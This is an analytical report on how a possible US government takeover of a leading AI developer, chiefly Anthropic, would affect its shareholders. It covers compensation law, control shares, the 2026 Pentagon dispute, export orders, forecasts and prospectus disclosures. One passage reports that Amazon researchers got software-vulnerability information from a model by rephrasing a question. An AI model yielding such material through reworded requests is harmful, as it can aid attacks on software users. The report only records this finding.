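Court rulings on failing companies are probably a poor guide to what shareholders of a successful AI developer would receive. The reasoning in both cases starts from a company that would have collapsed without public money. A developer with paying customers and willing investors would be worth a great deal without state support, and a court would have no basis for assuming otherwise. In *Grainger* the judges also said that taking property without compensation is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances. The rulings are more relevant to the struggling outcome, in which the developer is worth only $0.2 trillion and investors would lose little if they were paid nothing.

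The distinction is less secure than it looks because AI developers, like Northern Rock, depend on continually raising money. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure leaves the developer needing public support, and the state could then cite AIG. Shareholders would have to show that the state had caused the crisis. Northern Rock's shareholders blamed regulators for the bank's crisis, but the European Court of Human Rights found that they had not proved it.

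Kalash lists help that states already give AI companies, including computing power, chip access, energy support and contracts. A government might make a similar argument on a smaller scale, that part of any developer's value came from this help. The argument would be hard to win against a company that had also paid taxes and sold most of its products privately, but it could lower a settlement.

### Taking only the control shares

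A state might not need to buy most of the company. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and still let the government appoint the board. Many technology companies have made control even cheaper by separating votes from economic ownership. For example, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 61% of the votes.

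Anthropic has gone further. Its prospectus describes two special shares:

| Share | Holder | Power | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoints a majority of the board | None |
| Class F | Founder LLC | Holds 50.1% of the votes | None |

Together, the two holders can elect every director, and the founders' company can decide any other shareholder vote. Porcaro suggests that the government could take just these two shares. It would have to pay for control of Anthropic, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list. If a court valued control at 2% of that, the government would owe $28 billion.

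These shares don't trade, so they have no market price. The closest comparison Porcaro mentions is Alphabet, Google's parent, whose non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to its voting ones. But Alphabet's founders keep control whichever shares an outsider buys, so the discount reflects only the value of votes that can't change the outcome, and buying actual control would cost more. However, under *Cors*, the price would exclude any value that comes from the government's own special need for control.

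Porcaro doubts that a takeover like this will happen soon. He calls the legal approach fairly novel, thinks a court might be skeptical, and notes that shareholders would sue and engineers might leave. The takeover would give the state no right to the profits, so it suits a government that fears the technology much better than one that wants the money.

The other shareholders would still own all of the company's economic value, and would have to argue that the state had effectively taken their property too. Porcaro thinks they would have a stronger case if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business much as before. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit. Its prospectus also warns that the Trust may act against shareholders' economic interests. Buyers have in a sense accepted control by someone who doesn't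 maximize their returns, but they have not agreed to control by the Pentagon.

The AIG litigation suggests that shareholders would also struggle to recover losses caused by the new management. A claim that it had damaged the business would normally belong to the company, whose board the government would now appoint. Shareholders could sue on the company's behalf if they showed that its directors could not judge the matter impartially, but any damages would go to the company. The Federal Circuit described an exception in Delaware law, which also governs Anthropic, for cases where a controlling shareholder makes the company issue it too many shares for too little in return. Delaware's Supreme Court abolished that exception in 2021, so a claim that the government had used its control to issue itself cheap shares would probably belong to the company too.

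### How far the payment moves the price

The three-outcome example shows how much depends on compensation. The table keeps the overall chance of a takeover at 5% and varies what the state pays. In the middle columns, the state takes the company in half of the $20 trillion outcomes. In the last column, the 5% chance is spread evenly across all outcomes, with the same recovery share.

| Payment for the $20 trillion company | Recovery share | Value today | Loss | Loss if spread evenly |
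|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $1.03 trillion | 32% | 5% |
| $3.08 trillion | 15% | $1.11 trillion | 27% | 4% |
| $4 trillion | 20% | $1.13 trillion | 26% | 4% |
| $10 trillion | 50% | $1.28 trillion | 16% | 2.5% |
| $16 trillion | 80% | $1.43 trillion | 6% | 1% |
| $20 trillion | 100% | $1.53 trillion | none | none |

Each ten-point increase in the recovery share adds about 3.2% to the company's value when the state takes only the most successful company, and half a percent when the risk is the same regardless of success. In the $3.08 trillion row, the state pays the full market price from before the news became public. Investors can still lose 27% even if they are right that the government will obey the Fifth Amendment.

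State support offsets little of the loss from a takeover. If the government rescued the company in its worst outcome and doubled its value there from $0.2 trillion to $0.4 trillion, the average value would rise by $0.08 trillion, whereas the takeover at $4 trillion lowers it by $0.8 trillion.

Seizing the control shares would hurt investors less each time, but it could happen far more often because it would cost the state little. Suppose the state took control in every $20 trillion outcome and in half of the $2 trillion outcomes, and the other shareholders kept 70% of their value under state management. The chance of a takeover would be 35%, and investors would lose 24%, almost as much as in the rarer seizure at $4 trillion.

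Investors therefore shouldn't set the recovery share and the takeover rate separately. A state that could take the $20 trillion company for nothing might do so every time, which would cost investors 65% of the value today. If it had to pay $16 trillion, it might take the company in only a fifth of those cases, and the loss would be under 3%.

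## How likely a takeover is and what would trigger it

The US government has never taken over a leading AI developer, but the record is too short for investors to infer much from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together account for about twenty company-years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Even if the true takeover rate were 14% a year per company, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. An investor who wants to defend a rate of 1% rather than 10% has to use weaker evidence, mainly what officials did in their 2026 dispute with Anthropic and what forecasters expected them to do.

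### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

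On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to let the military use Claude without restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on those terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats that day. Amodei called them contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

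Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was much narrower, shutting the company out of contracts involving national security systems.

The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026). The wider ban was the main danger, because so many large American companies supply the military. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

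Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that officials had not really feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential only days before he called it a threat. On March 4, a senior Pentagon official was still writing to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

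The appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the designation, upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment of the risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing authorized work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

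This dispute is mixed evidence about how likely a takeover is. Officials went from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban in three days, over two contract terms. But they responded to Anthropic's refusal by dropping the company, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. Officials who thought they couldn't do without Claude would have had more reason to carry out the other threat.

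### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and has been renewed by Congress many times. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained its powers during the dispute in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The mildest is the power to demand information, which the Biden administration used on AI developers in 2023. A priority order goes further by putting the government first in line for a product the company already sells. Agencies routinely place such orders, including for software.

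The Act also lets a president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have hardly tested either power.

Whether these powers could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favored the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend. Federal rules let companies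 refuse orders for products they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and forcing a developer to change what its model will do raises free speech questions.

Under an order to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's shareholders would have kept their shares and their board, and the company would have kept its other customers. The main damage would probably have come from employees leaving, and Mowshowitz thought very large numbers could leave if Anthropic gave in. An order to retrain the model would be more like a takeover. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, observed that compelling a company to make a product comes closer to nationalization than asking it for information. Retraining orders would become a takeover if officials could issue them whenever they disliked a model.

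Disobeying one of these orders is a crime. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order, which could take days. The threat of an order can also be enough to make a company comply. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes.

Trump used the Defense Production Act in June for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes administrations of both parties for stretching the definition of national defense to turn a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. That history makes it easier to imagine any president using the Act on an AI developer.

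### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. It had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

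A warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, led to the order. Amazon's researchers reportedly found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5 by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, points out that Amazon also sells rival models. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model that can write secure code.

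The export order, which the government issued because of what a model could do, is the closest thing so far to a capability-triggered takeover. But the government took no shares or board seats, and the restriction was temporary. Officials didn't need Congress or a court to issue the order. A takeover would need money and probably a new law, so the speed of the order doesn't show that a takeover could happen as quickly.

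David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected Anthropic and the government to make peace within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. If that cycle repeated, they would have eight or nine confrontations a year, compared with the two that stand out in 2026.

### What forecasters expected

Just before the February deadline, prediction markets gave a 14% chance that Anthropic would comply, a 16% chance that the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, and a 23% chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act on it. Mowshowitz, who reported these odds, thought the Pentagon had probably dropped the idea of a designation. The Pentagon did make the designation, but Anthropic didn't comply and the government didn't use the Act.

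Events with a 16% chance happen about one time in six, so one surprise doesn't show that the bettors were careless. But someone with no information who answered 50% to all three questions would have done slightly better, measured by average squared error, the usual way to score forecasts. All three questions concerned the same dispute, so this is a very small test.

The forecast question closest to a takeover is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14% in April 2026. With about twenty months left, that implies a takeover rate of roughly 9% a year. Under the formula from the cost-of-capital view, if investors recover half of their holding, a 9% rate would cut the value of the fast-growing company from $1,000 billion to $400 billion. The 2% rate used earlier cut it to $750 billion.

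That number is too unreliable to price a company on, because only about four people had traded in the market. The question is also broadly worded. It resolves to yes if, among other things, the government gains the power to overrule the company's leadership on deploying its models. The June export order arguably met that condition for a while, although shareholders kept everything they owned.

Other markets took bets on whether the government would take a stake in a company before 2027. Anthropic's odds fell from 26% to 16% over three days in May (Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027*, 2026). They were about 36% on June 13, the day after the export order (Monexus News' *Anthropic sits at the centre of a Washington bet on frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's odds jumped 46 points to 64% in early June, after Trump, Senator Sanders and Sam Altman had all supported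 some kind of public stake (Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*).

These odds are a poor guide to the takeover rate because a donated 5% stake would count the same as a majority. They do show how fast opinion moves on political news, since Anthropic's odds more than doubled within a few weeks. An investor who recalculated the takeover rate from these odds every month would get a very unstable valuation.

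### Capability, failure and politics

A single takeover forecast also combines cases that would cost shareholders very different amounts. Their loss depends on how the company would otherwise have fared, which varies largely with the state's reason for stepping in.

A takeover prompted by a company's capabilities, or by an emergency that makes them urgent, mostly removes the best outcomes for investors. Besides a model that crosses a threshold of power, The Cairo Review lists several events that could push Washington toward harder control: regulators learning of a big jump in capability too late, the military coming to depend on one developer's models, or China making a breakthrough. All of these are more likely to affect a leading company than a struggling one. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence,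 which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning.

In the worst outcomes, financial failure would lead to a takeover. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed this in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that AI developers may never be sustainably profitable, because their models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandon the companies, they argue, the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. They think the products are too useful to the public to disappear, whatever the shares are worth.

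A rescue like this could put a floor under the value of the shares, but Schneier and Sanders rule out a golden parachute for executives or investors. Shareholders would then do no better than in an ordinary bankruptcy, where they usually get nothing. A government in a hurry might be more generous. AIG's shareholders, for example, kept about a fifth of a company that would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

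Investors could gain from such a policy even without receiving a payment. Lenders and chip suppliers might offer better terms to a company they expect the state to rescue, and customers would worry less about losing service. If better terms turned one in ten of the worst outcomes in the three-outcome example into the $2 trillion outcome, the developer's average value would rise by about 2%.

Political triggers depend more on elections and public anger than on a company's performance. The supply chain designation fits this pattern, since Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. So do the proposals for public stakes, which would take the same fraction of a company whether it did well or badly.

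The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is another political proposal. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and some of its precursors, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A ban would not give the state shares or profits, but it would remove the same outcomes from a developer's valuation as a takeover triggered by capability.

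The table applies an example of each trigger to the three-outcome developer. The chances are invented.

| Trigger | What happens | Chance | Change in average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The state takes the company in half of the $20 trillion outcomes and pays $4 trillion | 5% | −26% |
| Failure, no payment | The state takes the company in half of the $0.2 trillion outcomes and pays nothing | 20% | −1.3% |
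| Failure, generous payment | The same, but the state pays $0.5 trillion | 20% | +1.9% |
| Politics, public stake | A law gives the state a tenth of the shares for free in every outcome | 20% | −2% |
| Politics, ban | A law turns the $20 trillion outcome into a $2 trillion one | 10% | −6% |

A takeover after a failure is four times as likely as one prompted by capability, but shareholders' expected loss from it is a twentieth as large, even if they receive no compensation. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of any takeover at 25%. If that combines a 20% chance of an uncompensated takeover after a failure with a 5% chance of one prompted by capability, investors' expected loss is 27%. If the whole 25% is the chance of a takeover after a failure, their expected loss is less than 2%. Markets that cover only whether the government will take control can't distinguish between these cases.

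### Why the state might never need to own a developer

The best argument that a takeover is unlikely is that officials can get most of what they want by easier means. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the Pentagon's obvious choice in February was to cancel the contract and buy from somebody else. The Pentagon chose a harsher course but was still able to switch suppliers, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

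The Cairo Review expects Washington to escalate in stages. Washington would first demand reports and testing, then require permission for risky releases, and then draw the developers into classified work with priority for the government. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The executive order of June 2026 is near the beginning of this sequence. It rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to models before release. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution that officials could not settle quickly.

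The court cases could raise or lower the risk of a takeover. If the full appeals court overturns the supply chain designation, Anthropic will be safer from blacklisting, but future officials will have lost an easy way to put pressure on a developer and might ask Congress for stronger powers. If the designation survives, the government has less reason to take ownership of a developer, though Anthropic's shareholders could still lose a lot of business in another dispute.

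Evidence from 2026 may also become outdated quickly, because the Pentagon had several good suppliers that year. Mythos 5 already gave officials a reason to worry about a particular company's model. In early June Anthropic published an essay on models getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If one developer built such a model well before the others, neither its customers nor the military could simply switch to a competitor.

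Measures short of a takeover work best on products. An export order controls who may use a model, and a contract sets the terms of use, but neither governs what a developer does with an unreleased model in its own data centers. A government worried about self-improving AI would want authority over the research itself. It might get that through licensing and resident inspectors, leaving the shares in private hands. But if officials could stop or redirect a company's main research program indefinitely, shareholders would have lost control of that program even if they still owned the company.

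An investor can use this argument to make a rough estimate of the yearly chance of a takeover, based on how many serious confrontations occur each year and how likely each is to end in a takeover. Suppose a leading developer has two a year, as Anthropic did in 2026. While the government can buy similar models elsewhere, perhaps one confrontation in a hundred would end in a takeover, so the yearly chance would be about 2%. Neither of the 2026 confrontations ended in a takeover, but two cases are too few to show whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten. If the company pulled so far ahead that the government couldn't buy a similar model elsewhere, the chance per confrontation might be one in five. The yearly chance would then be 36%, and a takeover within two years would be more likely than not.

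## What share prospectuses tell investors about takeover

Two confrontations in one year are too few for investors to estimate a takeover rate, so they might look for better evidence in the companies' own disclosures. Before an AI developer can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus, which describes the business to buyers and includes risk factors, or warnings about dangers to the business. Managers who deal with officials should know more about those dangers than outsiders do. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But these warnings don't include probabilities, and companies have good reasons to warn about things they don't expect.

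### Why lawyers include remote dangers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court ruled that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

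By that test, even a remote risk of takeover can belong in a prospectus. In the three-outcome example, a 1% chance that the state takes the $20 trillion company for $4 trillion lowers the average value by about 5%, the threshold accountants often use as a first test of whether an error in a company's accounts matters.

People who buy shares in an offering can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Adding one more sentence to a 93-page section takes them almost no effort. The banks have a particular reason to want a sentence about nationalization, because after a takeover the government would control the company, and disappointed buyers might find the banks easier to sue.

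The incentive to disclose is weaker for distant risks, because buyers must sue under this law within three years of the offering. If managers privately expected a takeover more than three years after the offering and said nothing, buyers could no longer sue over the omission by the time it happened.

A takeover warning in a prospectus should change an investor's estimate less if most companies would include one regardless of their risk. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of takeover is serious, at 5% a year, and a 90% chance that it is slight, at 0.5% a year, for an average of 0.95% a year. If lawyers would include a warning in 95% of the serious cases and 80% of the slight ones, reading it should raise the investor's estimate only to 1.02%. Finding no warning should change the estimate more, lowering it to 0.62%. If lawyers would include the warning in only 20%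 of the slight cases, reading it should raise the estimate to about 2%.

Risk warnings can also omit probabilities that managers have stated elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's prospectus contains no such number, but it does disclose that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

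Readers disagreed about how alarming the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus were. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called them some of the most extreme in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both could be right, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz with what he thinks the danger is. If "concerns have been raised" can describe a risk that the chief executive puts at 10% or more, similar wording about nationalization could describe almost any probability.

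### What Anthropic disclosed about the government

Courts are stricter about events that have already happened. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore had good reason to present its clashes with Washington as facts, and investors can learn more from those passages than from the hypothetical ones.

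Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus at the start of October, and Business Standard ran the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic published the filing on October 26. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects its main political passages, and *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) covers the passages about China.

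| Government action | Status in October 2026 | What Anthropic told investors to expect | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the supply chain designation | Still in court | Possible material revenue losses or disruption | Business Standard |
| Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Over, but could return | Possible reputational harm, whatever the outcome | Business Standard |
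| Investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in contracts or visa decisions | Possible | Harsher treatment than rivals in a similar position | Stanciuc |
| Limits on serving customers linked to China | Possible | A smaller market and new compliance duties | Zhou |

Every consequence in the table reduces revenue or raises costs, and none takes away anyone's shares, so an analyst can account for them in the cash forecast. For example, Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

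The mention of visas could matter more than it seems to. Foreign staff who need permission to work in the United States hold some of Anthropic's research know-how. Refusing their visas could badly damage the company, and shareholders would have a very weak claim to compensation because the government would have taken no property.

Anthropic wrote that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," and that it expected to keep taking such positions. Shareholders have little power to reverse that choice, because the founders' company will hold just over half of the votes. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thought the company was right to worry about its regulatory future with the midterm elections approaching.

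Investors can also use the filing to estimate how often a developer clashes with the government. Besides the Pentagon case and the possible return of export controls, Anthropic disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for testing models before release, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. An antitrust inquiry into a cloud contract is much less likely to end in a takeover than a dispute over weapons, so it would be a mistake to count five confrontations a year instead of two, give each a one in a hundred chance of ending in a takeover, and raise the takeover rate from 2% to almost 5%.

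Some passages that aren't about the government are also relevant to takeover risk. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop," meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. If that reading is correct, Anthropic told shareholders that its commercial success depends on a capability that could prompt a takeover. The option view assumes this same link between success and takeover.

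An accident could also lead to a takeover. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company facing claims that large might need public money to survive. Its shareholders would then be more like AIG's in 2008 than like the owners of a thriving business.

### Does Anthropic's prospectus name nationalization?

Two accounts of the filing seem to conflict on whether it warns of a government takeover. Nolan highlighted five threats, grouping the Pentagon dispute and "possible nationalization" under political risks. Porcaro, writing two weeks later, thought the filing "may be missing" a warning that the government could seize control of Anthropic at a steep discount.

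The accounts are compatible because Porcaro meant a seizure of only the two control shares, not an ordinary nationalization. Any payment for those shares would presumably go to the founders' company and the trust, not to public shareholders. Anthropic could warn about nationalization in general without alerting shareholders to this possibility.

They also relied on different versions. Nolan wrote on the day Anthropic published the first, while Porcaro cited an amended filing. Anthropic could have deleted a passage in between, but this seems unlikely because a company gains little by withdrawing a warning that a journalist has already reported. An amendment in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

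Anthropic most likely mentioned nationalization but did not describe a seizure of the control shares. Nolan's heading could refer to a separate warning or to one word in a list of government measures. Either way, the mention should barely change an investor's estimate of the takeover rate if most law firms would have included it. A statement about what shareholders would receive would be more useful, because their loss depends heavily on the recovery share.

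The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel" and sets out the rights of the control shares. It doesn't mention that a government might be able to take those shares cheaply, but a careful buyer could have worked out Porcaro's scenario from the cover.

SEC staff send companies comment letters on their filings, and the SEC publishes these no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. The letters could show whether the staff asked Anthropic to add anything about government action.

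### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's prospectus is the natural comparison for judging whether Anthropic's warning is unusual, because it also covers an AI developer, xAI. Risk factors took up at most 15% of the pages in SpaceX's prospectus and 28% of those in Anthropic's. But Anthropic's section includes long passages on misaligned models and biological weapons, so the page counts don't show whether SpaceX listed a takeover of xAI as a risk.

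Government contractors often caution investors about changes in policy. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) makes this point and mentions SpaceX, whose filing discussed fostering strong relationships. Anthropic stands out because it could describe a relationship that had already broken down.

Even a clear warning about takeover from SpaceX would be hard to apply to Anthropic. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, so officials had less reason to threaten it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also earns money from rockets, and its shareholders would keep that business if a state took only xAI. However, President Trump included xAI when he talked about government stakes in AI companies.

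OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially, so it can keep its risk factors private until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until it publishes them, the closest equivalent is the warning in its old operating agreement that investors should think of their investment as a donation, which did not mention governments.

OpenAI's prospectus will be a useful comparison with Anthropic's because different lawyers are working on it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named Wilson Sonsini as the law firm for Anthropic's listing, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI's. If both companies warn of nationalization in similar words, the warning may have become standard for AI developers. If OpenAI says much more than Anthropic about what shareholders would be paid, investors should take that difference more seriously.

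### What analysts asked about before the listing

Analysts who covered Anthropic before its listing focused mostly on its business. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a June note, raised concerns about the company's dependence on suppliers, its governance and its reliance on one product. Claude Code, its programming tool, was bringing in $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of the business coding market. PitchBook worried that if this market stopped growing or split among specialized tools, Anthropic's revenue base would narrow before the company could diversify.

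PitchBook also thought that a lead on AI benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost to customers of switching to a rival lasts. It didn't apply this to takeovers, but the short half-life might make one less attractive, because a government that seized the model would soon lose its advantage unless it also kept the research going. Much of what shareholders are paying for is the long-term business with corporate customers, which is of little use to the military.

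In its investment newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Weiss Ratings complained that the debate had been about growth and had hardly touched on whether the government would let Anthropic profit. Newsletters have an interest in claiming that Wall Street has missed something. But Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, did not include government action among his ten main takeaways from the filing, though he covered regulation and the Pentagon's designation in their own sections further down.

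Days after the June export order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI developers should have expected government intervention, because the companies were spending trillions to build something powerful enough to scare people. He was talking about the export order, but his argument applies equally well to a takeover.

Takeover was therefore probably not among analysts' main published concerns, though this doesn't show that they thought it unlikely. An analyst can check a forecast of coding revenue every quarter, but a forecast of takeover could go untested for ten years. The published debate was also incomplete, because banks that sell a company's shares normally wait until after the listing to publish research on it.

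## How AI valuations moved when the state intervened

Investors' trades reflect their view of takeover risk, even if no analyst writes about it. If the 2026 disputes with Washington made investors more afraid of a takeover, AI developers' valuations should have been lower than they otherwise would have been. Anthropic is a good test case because it was at the center of both disputes and sold shares before, between and after them.

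### Three prices and two disputes

Anthropic raised money at a $380 billion valuation on February 12, 2026, twelve days before the Pentagon's ultimatum. It raised again in May at a $965 billion valuation, after the supply chain designation and before the export order. By the November listing, the export restrictions had ended, but an appeals court had upheld the designation. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The range was $70 to $78, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports.

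These prices are easier to interpret alongside annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In February, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion. For the later dates, four times a quarter's revenue gives a rough equivalent. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, which puts the second quarter at about $11.5 billion. It also reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

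| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | State of the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Pentagon still negotiating |
| May | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 | Designation in force, lawsuits under way |
| November | $1,500 billion | $68 billion | 22 | Designation upheld, export order over |

The second column doesn't show that investors ignored the government's intervention. If investors in February had correctly forecast the next three months of revenue, the shares would have gained only the few percent that any investment should earn in that time. Instead, they rose to about 2.4 times their February value by May, after subtracting the $65 billion of new money. Investors must have received a great deal of good news, which could have hidden a lot of bad news.

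The bad news could have lowered the share price substantially. Revenue rose 3.3 times between the two rounds. If the shares had risen in step with revenue and fear of a takeover had then removed 28% of their value, they would have ended up at the price they actually reached. That loss is slightly more than the 26% in the three-outcome example, where the state takes half of the $20 trillion companies for $4 trillion.

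The fall in the multiple from 27 to 21 is the same 28% gap, slightly narrowed by the new money, and it has a more ordinary explanation. Investors pay a high multiple of revenue because they expect growth. Once some of that growth has happened, less remains ahead, so the multiple tends to fall even if the federal government does nothing.

Comparing developers doesn't help much either. OpenAI has a lower revenue multiple than Anthropic, even though it let the military use its models for all lawful purposes and so should carry less political risk and sell at a higher multiple. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Its March valuation of $852 billion is 17 times that revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic. The March price is out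 of date, but the obvious reason for the difference is that Anthropic was growing and OpenAI was not.

### Eleven days of trading

Anthropic's shares opened on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They closed at just over $97. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put the company's value that day at over $1.3 trillion.

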